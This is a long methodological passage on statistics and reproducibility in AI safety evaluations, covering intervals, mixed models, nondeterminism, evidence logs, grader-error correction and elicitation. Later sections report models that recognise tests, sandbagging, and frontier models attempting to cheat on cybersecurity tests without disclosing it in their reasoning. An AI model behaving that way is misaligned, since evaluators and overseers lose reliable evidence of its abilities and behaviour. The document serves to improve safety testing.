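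In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated scores of 47% for coding, with an interval from 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval from 83% to 85%. The ordinary 95% intervals are virtually the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so with this much data the Bayesian model made almost no difference to the separate scores. The paper calls the conventional standard errors misleading because they are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals, but a standard error is only about half of a 95% margin of error.

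The case for HiBayES is stronger on agent tasks. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general assistants, with about ten attempts per task and setting. For most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits such data poorly, so they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. It predicted the data better, and they recommend it for agent evaluations generally.

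One of the framework's rules is unreliable for safety claims because a smaller test makes it easier to conclude that two models are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose the old model succeeds at 40% of 400 tasks, with an interval from about 35% to 45%, and the new model succeeds at 5 of only 10 tasks, with an interval from about 24% to 76%. The second interval contains the first, so the models are equivalent under this rule. To show equivalence, the developer needs to set a limit in advance, as in an uplift study, and the whole interval for the difference between the models' success rates must lie within it.

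#### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which are also hierarchical models. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The analysis produces an interval for generalized accuracy.

The approach was applied to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the ordinary formula gave the widest intervals, averaging several runs per question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

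A mixed model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency in answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. NIST reports that answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but results varied more between questions. A tester with money for more tests should therefore favour new questions for the table task and extra runs for the logic task. Testers can also use the difficulty estimates to find questions that may contain mistakes, and check them before anyone relies on the score.

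#### What the extra assumptions cost

The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. NIST says mixed models estimate uncertainty more efficiently when they are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions suit the data. Such models usually assume that question difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, which seems doubtful for agent tasks that models always pass or always fail. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that a mixed model also applies one variance to all clusters, even if some scenarios have nearly identical variants and others do not. The clustered standard error does not need this assumption, so comparing it with the mixed model's standard error is a practical check.

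When data are scarce, the prior can influence the result of a Bayesian analysis more than the data do. If 20 requests all produce harmless answers and every harm rate was considered equally plausible beforehand, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 13%. If the developer instead chooses a prior worth another 98 harmless answers, the bound is 2.5%. Tests of a very similar model might justify that prior, but the report has to state the prior. An auditor should recompute the bound with a neutral prior to see how much of the claim comes from the new data.

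The output of a mixed model is also easy to misread. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of mistakes and overconfidence in language models, used mixed models and found that its items differed so much in difficulty that odds ratios for a given item exceeded those for all items pooled. With differences that large, a standard approximation converts an odds ratio of 4 for a given item to only about 2 across all items, so a developer who reports 4 as the overall effect overstates it.

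An outsider with the marks can recompute Wilson's interval or a paired difference in a spreadsheet. To reproduce the interval from a hierarchical model, they also need the model's exact specification, priors, code and software version, and random draws may still change the last digit. A developer should therefore publish a simple interval beside the hierarchical one and explain any large difference between them.

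### Choosing a method

The table gives a default for each type of data, which covers only sampling error. Marking errors add further uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small when a language model did the marking.

| Type of data | Method | Common mistake |
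|---|---|---|
| One success rate, separate items | Wilson's interval; Clopper-Pearson if coverage must never fall below 95% | Normal approximation on a small sample or a rate near 0% or 100% |
| No failures observed | Upper bound 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n | Reporting 0% without a bound; counting rewordings as independent trials |
| Partial-credit scores, large sample | Standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, times 1.96 | Using p(1 − p) for scores that are not simply right or wrong |
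| Items in many clusters | Clustered standard error | Treating every variant as a separate item |
| Items in few clusters | Ordinary margin times √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), with ρ from earlier data | Estimating the variation between clusters from only two or three |
| Several runs per item, claim about similar items | Standard error of the item averages | Pooling all runs as independent results |
| Several runs per item, claim about these items only | Standard error from the variation between runs | Including the variation between items |
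| Two models, same items | Paired difference; Bonett-Price for 15 to 100 items | Checking whether two separate intervals overlap |
| Two separate groups, as in an uplift study | √(SE_A² + SE_B²); Newcombe's interval for small groups | Treating "not significant" as proof of no difference |
| Many models, subject areas or tasks with few results each | Hierarchical or mixed model, with raw counts and a simple interval beside it | Publishing only the pooled estimate; leaving out the priors and diagnostics |

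## Making the result reproducible

A developer can choose the right formula and still publish an interval that nobody else gets. Calls for a "reproducible" result mix up three demands. In a recomputation, an outsider runs the developer's analysis on the developer's recorded marks and should get exactly the same score and interval. In a rerun, someone gives the same tasks to the same model again and should get a consistent score. In a replication, another team builds its own set-up and should reach the same conclusion about the risk. The Code's definition of reproducibility, which assumes the same data, techniques, code and conditions, covers recomputations and reruns but not replications.

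Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had AI agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, but rerunning the agent with the same data, instructions and budget produced scores with a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, about 50 times as much. That was more than the 0.0095 spread between the average scores of the six agent-model combinations they compared. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

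Judging whether a rerun is "consistent" with the original result requires a numerical tolerance. If identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, two single runs will be within 1.96 × √2 × 1.5 ≈ 4.2 points of each other 95% of the time. If the developer and the auditor each average five runs, the tolerance shrinks to 1.9 points. Publishing the tolerance prevents a dispute over whether an auditor's score that is 3 points lower is consistent with the developer's.

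A replication has to reach the same conclusion, but its figures may differ. Suppose a developer gets no harmful answers to 300 requests, and another team gets one harmful answer to 300 comparable requests. The second result disproves the statement "the model gives no harmful answers", but it strengthens the claim that the harm rate is below 1%, because one harmful answer in the combined 600 gives an upper bound of about 0.8%.

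### Randomness in the model and on the server

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it computes for all possible tokens. Testers can make the draws repeat by fixing the seed, which is the starting value of the random-number generator. They can also avoid random draws by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token.

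Experiments confirm Miller's warning that the temperature can change the score itself. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setting. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both of its temperature settings.

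Even at temperature zero, reruns can differ because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. On a shared server, that order can depend on other people's requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing work from Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the server processes requests in batches, and that changing the batch size can change the order of the calculation, even though the arithmetic may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is selected, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of processors also changed results. Fixing the seed does not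 prevent these differences, because the seed controls only the random draws in sampling.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs at temperature zero gave different outcomes on 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) with one model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another. The total score can change much less, because gains and losses offset each other. If each of the 113 changes was equally likely to go either way, the total would typically move by only about 1.1 percentage points (√113/980).

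Agents' results are especially prone to vary between runs because each step builds on the one before. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. On a single expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, 35.2% of the variation in final scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same model.

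Some recent agents' scores vary much less between runs. GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks in *cua-speedrun* (2026), although its average of about 91% left little room for variation. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents on program optimisation in three rounds, and their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round. A ranking can stay stable despite this much noise, but a stable ranking doesn't help a developer who has to show that a score is below a danger threshold.

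More runs reduce the noise, but detecting small gains takes many of them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Outsiders usually reach a model through an interface that the provider controls. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "version drift" to mean that the provider keeps the same model but changes its delivery, for instance by adjusting safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that providers choose the temperature, the cutoffs for unlikely tokens and the default instructions, usually without documenting them.

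*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how often this happens. The researchers queried 189 interfaces from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities that the models assigned to a single token. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 interfaces, about 15% of the total. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to be stable. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. The method can detect harmless adjustments, so the count does not show how many of the changes would have affected a safety score.

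A dated model name does little to make a result reproducible, because the configuration may change while the name stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concerns this case. It is also legally awkward because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model in a developer's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

A developer can solve most of this for its own model because it has the weights. It can hash the weight files and the serving configuration, store the hash with the results, and keep the files. An outsider who tests through a public interface cannot check the hash, but can ask the model a small fixed set of questions before and after the main test and look for a shift in the answers.

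### Tools, scaffolds and graders

An agent's environment can also change between runs. A web search may return different pages a month later, a software package may be updated, or a virtual machine may fail to start. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed. The full report on the same exercise, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), adds that some public datasets used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the same request to a tool could produce a different reply each time. The organisers instead wrote fixed tools by hand, which makes reruns fairer but the test less realistic.

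The scaffold can affect a score far more than randomness does. At the same temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in Bjarnason and colleagues' own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in another, R2E-Gym. The difference of nearly 29 percentage points is about 20 times the standard deviation between identical runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2026 study by Lewis in which a change to how the scaffold managed the model's context raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Another team using its own scaffold is therefore unlikely to replicate a score. If the test concerns a dangerous capability, the higher score deserves more weight, because a capable attacker would look for the better scaffold.

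Prompts had a smaller and less certain effect in the joint exercise. One model solved 56.5% of the tasks in Intercode, a hacking benchmark, with the standard prompt and 50.8% with a prompt that contained a worked example. However, the statistical analysis across all the variations found no significant effect of prompts.

A language model used as a grader adds randomness to the marks, and its provider may change it without notice or eventually withdraw it. UK AISI reports that two grader models disagreed with human markers on about 23% and 28% of cases. Because every mark was a pass or a fail, replacing one grader with the other would have changed at least about 5% of the marks, and possibly as many as 51%, without any change in the model under test. A developer who has to replace a grader can re-mark the stored answers with the new one and report both scores.

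### The evidence package

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network of government institutes, now abbreviated to NAAIMES, recommends keeping full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test code. The table extends this list to everything an outsider would need to reproduce the result. An environment image is a saved copy of the operating system, files and software that an agent worked with.

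| Record | What an outsider can do with it | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model version identifier, with hashes of the weights and serving configuration | Confirm that the tested model is the released one | Recording only the public name |
| Prompts | Rerun the test; group rewordings of one scenario into a cluster | Saving the question but not the system instructions or worked examples |
| Item-level results, one row per attempt | Recompute the score and the interval | Saving only the average for each item |
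| Transcripts and grader logs | Re-mark the answers; look for crashes and refusals | Keeping only the final answers |
| Seeds and sampling settings | Repeat the random draws | Expecting a seed to make a shared server repeatable |
| Code, with its commit hash | Run the same version of the test | Linking to a repository that has since changed |
| Environment image | Restore the same tools and files | Leaving out web pages that the agent visited |
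| Exclusions, with reasons | Recompute the score with and without them | Deleting the excluded runs |
| Analysis script | Get the same interval from the same marks | Leaving the random seed of a bootstrap or Bayesian analysis unfixed |

Recomputing the result requires only the item-level results, the exclusions and the script. The results file can have just one column each for the item, its cluster, the run and the mark.

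A headline percentage can't replace that file, even if the developer also reports the number of requests. Suppose a model refused 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 95%. If the requests are independent, Wilson's interval runs from 93.5% to 96.2%. But if they are 100 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the model treated all ten wordings of a scenario alike, the test contains 95 successes in 100 independent trials. The interval then runs from 89% to 98%, which is more than three times as wide.

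Excluding faulty tasks can change the score. A model might solve 20 of 100 hacking tasks and encounter a fault in the environment on 30 of the 80 it fails. Its score is 20% if the developer counts every task and 29% if the developer excludes the 30 faulty ones, so it stays below a danger threshold of 25% only if the faulty tasks count. UK AISI suggests considering such exclusions when faults repeatedly cause failures, but notes that the tasks in its exercise could still be solved in other ways, so neither figure is obviously right.

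Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show how to document these decisions. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. They published a verdict and a reason for every run their checks flagged, including the ones they cleared, so a reader who disagrees with an exclusion can put the run back and recompute the result.

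Transcripts can reveal problems that final accuracy scores don't show. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* gives the example of a customer-service benchmark, where a search of the transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final run. Without these labels, nobody can later rule out that the published result came from a lucky debugging run.

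### When the evidence has to stay secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of the package. Some questions are too dangerous to publish, and any published question can leak into training data. Scaffolds and prompts may also be trade secrets.

These reasons apply more strongly to some records than to others. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators openly state the purpose and method of a test but withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks. The plain results file could be public under such a rule. An attacker learns nothing useful from a row such as "item 112, cluster 14, run 3, fail", but if the file is complete, outsiders can use it to recompute every interval in the evaluation.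 The case for withholding prompts and transcripts is much stronger, although outsiders need them to rerun the tests and check the marks.

Releasing that material securely to the AI Office, as the Code suggests, protects it, but everyone else must then rely on the office to do the checking and report its findings.

Signed logs help reveal whether a developer has altered the record after a test. The testing software adds a hash of the previous entry to each new entry and signs the new entry with a secret key. If someone later deletes a failed run, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. The developer can publish the last hash on the day the test ends and show the log to an inspector months later. A signed log cannot prove that every test was recorded, because a developer could use other software for tests that might give unwelcome results.

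Developers never see the questions in a held-out test set. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme of July 2026 works this way. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply the datasets, developers volunteer their models, and the scores are published with measures of uncertainty. The same body can test each new model on the same unseen items under the same conditions, which makes comparisons over time much more believable.

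The programme began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tests cover controlling quantum devices (641 trials), checking human genome data (10,000) and recognising emergencies in images (3,000). With 10,000 independent trials, the 95% margin for an error rate is at most 1 percentage point. But none of the three subjects is among the risks that the Code requires developers to examine, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. For now, the programme is more useful to safety evaluators as a pattern to copy than as a source of evidence. Because the questions are hidden, outsiders also cannot inspect them for mistakes.

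### When national institutes run the same test

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the first results as 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8 ± 0.6% for the UK and 96.4 ± 0.5% for the US. The published table does not explain the ± figures, but they appear to be standard errors, because GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and √(0.948 × 0.052/1319) is 0.6 points. The 95% margins would be about twice as wide.

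Singapore's score was still much too low for chance to explain. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The logs revealed a fault that even a carefully computed confidence interval would not have shown.

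On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent more time improving its instructions and got 82.7. Each team had correctly measured how the model performs with a different amount of help, and the institutes reconciled the results partly by reporting the whole range of scores across prompting strategies.

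The second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025, examined testing in different languages and compared AI graders with human ones. The third, published that July, tested agents. In its cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office started from an agreed baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then varied the settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and removing a single tool had no significant effect. UK AISI acknowledges that the exercise had limited statistical power and a narrow choice of models, so it could easily have missed small effects. Because the teams shared a baseline, the exercise measured sensitivity to settings, not whether teams working separately would agree.

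The two published accounts of this exercise disagree on one result. UK AISI's summary states that Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose and that Model E was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues report the reverse, and both their statistical model and their discussion of the sampling settings support that version. The summary probably has the labels swapped. Anyone with the item-level results could check this in a few minutes.

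More recently, evaluators have pooled their work instead of duplicating it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports a joint evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model by the British institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gives a single set of results, with no comparison between the two teams, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The Wilson interval for that success rate runs from about 2% to 40%. If the true rate is 10%, a second team making ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes, and might then report in good faith that the model could not complete the attack.

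## Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only sampling error. The interval of 2% to 40% for Kimi K3's network attack accounts for luck in ten attempts, but not for the possibility that better tools would have made the model succeed more often, or that the defenders of a real network would have stopped it. Errors like these push a score in one direction however many tests the developer runs. A larger sample can make the interval more misleading because it narrows around the wrong value. If a model's true success rate is 30% but a weak set-up lowers its expected score to 25%, the 95% interval contains the true rate about 80% of the time with 100 tasks and only about 5% of the time with 1,000.

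### Under-elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. A developer that does too little of it gets a score that is too low. Appendix 3.2 of the Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises this risk. It lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools and extra computation at run time as possible techniques.

The developer can choose among these techniques, but the chapter by Samwald and colleagues sets two minimum duties. The developer must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario. It must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools, including use in products the developer is only considering.

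An auditor can check how well an evaluation matches misuse only if the scenario specifies the attacker's resources. The Code's glossary already describes such an attacker for its security rules, as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a long agent run costs €250, that budget would pay for 4,000 runs, so a developer that stopped at ten runs per task would have to explain why that was enough.

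On certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation had much larger effects than differences between model versions, according to a 2024 finding by the evaluation organisation METR, cited in *Frontier Lag* (2026). More recent measurements show that the effect depends heavily on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many disciplines), going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on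 just 12 problems, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular model.

The cybersecurity results bear most directly on safety claims. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show the full extent of what they could do.

Letting a model submit more than one answer added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 points without it. Both figures count a question as solved if any of the answers was right, which is too generous if the user cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A novice with five versions of a laboratory procedure probably cannot, although an attacker who tries out exploits on a server can tell at once which ones work.

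McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of computation instead of as a single score. They also calculate how fast the score is still rising at the token limit:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit)/log₁₀ 2.

If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, its score rises by 3/log₁₀ 2 ≈ 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. On that trend, an attacker who used ten times as many tokens would reach about 53%. This extrapolation could be too high or too low, but a reader who sees only the 43% has no reason to suspect that the score would go higher. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation methods from five of the eight developers it compared.

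Refusals and software faults also lower scores. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) cites a case from UK AISI in which a model refused roughly 30% of the tasks. If such a model could solve half of the tasks it refused and half of the others, it would score 35% instead of 50%. Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires developers to give their testers enough engineering support to find and fix such problems and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

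Even careful elicitation measures only the abilities that testers managed to draw out in the time they had. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities. It also suggests fine-tuning the model during testing if the developer plans to release the weights, presumably because anyone could fine-tune the model after release.

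### Models that recognise a test

A test of how a model tends to behave relies on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Recent models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

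A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and neither proves that it will behave differently when tested. Some developers look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower bounds, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

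There is also evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering models' internal signals of test awareness changed their safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise found that researchers could manipulate these signals. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless developers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

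The resulting error can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. The model may behave better because it is in a test, or worse because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code counts this as deception, and Appendix 3.2 requires developers to minimise the risk of it.

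Good behaviour in a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. A developer that sees no harmful answers in 300 independent scenarios can normally put the harm rate below 1%. If the model recognised 80% of the scenarios as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 60 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound rises to 4.9%. If it recognised all of them, the test provides no upper bound. The developer rarely knows which case applies.

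A partial remedy is to run each scenario twice, with and without obvious signs of a test, and compare the results as paired data. A clear difference shows that the original score depended on those signs. If there is no difference, the removed signs did not affect the score, but the model may be responding to signs that the testers did not think to remove.

### Grader error

A grader, whether a person or a language model, misses some violations and wrongly flags some harmless outputs. If it flags a share p of all outputs, catches a share s of the true violations and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the true rate r satisfies

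p = s × r + f × (1 − r), and therefore r = (p − f)/(s − f).

For a grader that flags 4% of outputs, catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, this gives

r = (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 2.6%.

About 26 of 1,000 outputs would be violations, and the grader would catch 20 or 21 of them. Nearly half of its 40 flags would be false.

The correction matters most when violations are rare. If 0.1% of content is prohibited and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are wrong. When violations are common, the correction may hardly change the result. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, corrected a measured rate of 26.1% to 26.5%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest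 uses to estimate how often people see prohibited content. They apply the correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the 4% example, the false-flag rate is half the measured rate.

#### Why the grader's error rates need intervals

The developer estimates the 80% and the 2% by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions. If the grader caught 40 of the 50 true violations they found and flagged 4 of the 200 harmless outputs, the Wilson interval for the false-flag rate would run from 0.8% to 5.0%. The corrected violation rate would be 4.0% if the false-flag rate were 0.8%, but with a false-flag rate of 4%, every flag could be false and the true violation rate could be zero.

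Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes this uncertainty:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f).

Here n is the number of outputs in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless outputs and violations that people checked. The table shows how the interval changes in the example, where n = 1,000.

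| Treatment of grader error | Estimated violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| Correct for it, treating the error rates as exact | 2.6% | 1.0% to 4.1% |
| Correct for it, with 200 harmless outputs checked | 2.6% | 0% to 5.5% |
| Correct for it, with 2,000 harmless outputs checked | 2.6% | 0.8% to 4.3% |

The uncorrected interval does not contain the corrected estimate. Most of the width of the interval in the third row comes from uncertainty in the false-flag rate, so the developer should have people check more harmless outputs. Checking more violations would barely narrow the interval. For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted formula, which gives almost the same interval here, 0% to 5.4%.

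If the grader flags nothing, missed violations are the main concern. With 300 clean results and a grader that catches 80% of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 1% to about 1%/0.80 = 1.25%.

#### When the correction fails

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of outputs changes, as long as the grader's decisions depend only on whether an output is a violation. That condition is doubtful when the outputs come from different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well one grader distinguished right from wrong biology answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In the same case study, using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was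 better.

The same thing could happen with a safety update. The grader flags 4% of the old version's outputs, as in the example, and 3.5% of the new version's. If the developer uses the grader's error rates from the old version for both estimates, the violation rate appears to fall from 2.6% to 1.9%. But if the new version writes in a plainer style and the grader wrongly flags only 0.5% of its harmless outputs, the true rate has risen to 3.8%. The developer can prevent this mistake by having people check a sample of outputs from each version.

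Red-teaming outputs are especially hard to grade because successful attacks often produce strange text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety graders with 6,642 human labels and found that the graders' accuracy often fell to near chance. The result probably overstates the problem for ordinary tests, since people labelled only outputs that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, and those include many difficult cases. It is still a good reason not to rely on the accuracy that a grader's maker measured on ordinary text.

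The corrected rate should therefore appear beside the raw one. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, does this. It first gives the rate of violations that software can verify, then a higher estimate that adds those flagged by a language model, and treats the corrected figure as a sensitivity analysis. Readers who distrust the language model can use the first rate as a lower bound.

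### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. In a test of dangerous abilities, it raises the score and makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the error is on the cautious side. In a refusal test, it makes the model look safer than it is, because a model that has learned to refuse those particular prompts may still comply with new ones.

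A developer can calculate the maximum size of this error if it can estimate the share of leaked prompts. In the worst case, the model fails only on prompts that did not leak, and its failure rate on new prompts is h/(1 − c), where h is the measured failure rate and c is the leaked share. For the model that refused 94% of the prompts in HarmBench, a leaked share of 20% would raise the failure rate from 6% to 7.5%, and a share of 50% would raise it to 12%. Searching the training data for exact wording gives only a minimum for c, because it misses paraphrases.

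Models can also find answers during the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching for solutions online. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal these attempts, and their written reasoning often did not mention them. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in its published figures. Its automated monitor misses some cases, so the rates of attempted cheating are lower bounds.

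When reviewers find cheating, the developer can report two scores, as with faulty tasks, counting the cheating attempts as successes in one and as failures in the other. If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts but uses a forbidden shortcut in 8 of those successes, the range is 22% to 30%.

Reading every transcript is often impractical. Mohl and colleagues built automated scanners to look for accessible answers, broken tools, guessable tasks and unclear answer formats, and found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks. They calculate that ruling out a flaw in more than 5% of transcripts takes about 75 clean transcripts if human reviewers catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 if a scanner catches 50%. These numbers agree with the rule of three, once it allows for missed flaws:

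transcripts needed ≈ 3/(0.05 × share of flaws caught).

The scanners' performance varied a lot between benchmarks, so a developer should measure it on transcripts with known flaws rather than assume the 50% figure applies.

### The gap between test and use

A score free of all these errors can still be a poor guide to what happens after release. Test conditions often differ from real use on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. This helps measure what a model could do for an attacker who gets past the safeguards, but the same score would overstate how often the released product helps attackers.

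Testers are sometimes mistaken about the conditions of their own tests. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A statistical correction cannot establish whether Claude would have acted the same way had it known the systems were real, so a reader of the transcripts has to judge that.

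Developers can measure parts of the gap between test and real conditions by adding one realistic feature at a time. If a model completes 20 of 40 simulated attacks on a network without alarms, and 12 of the same 40 after testers add alarms, the alarms lowered its success rate by 20 percentage points. This indicates how sensitive the result is to alarms, but it does not give the success rate against a real company.

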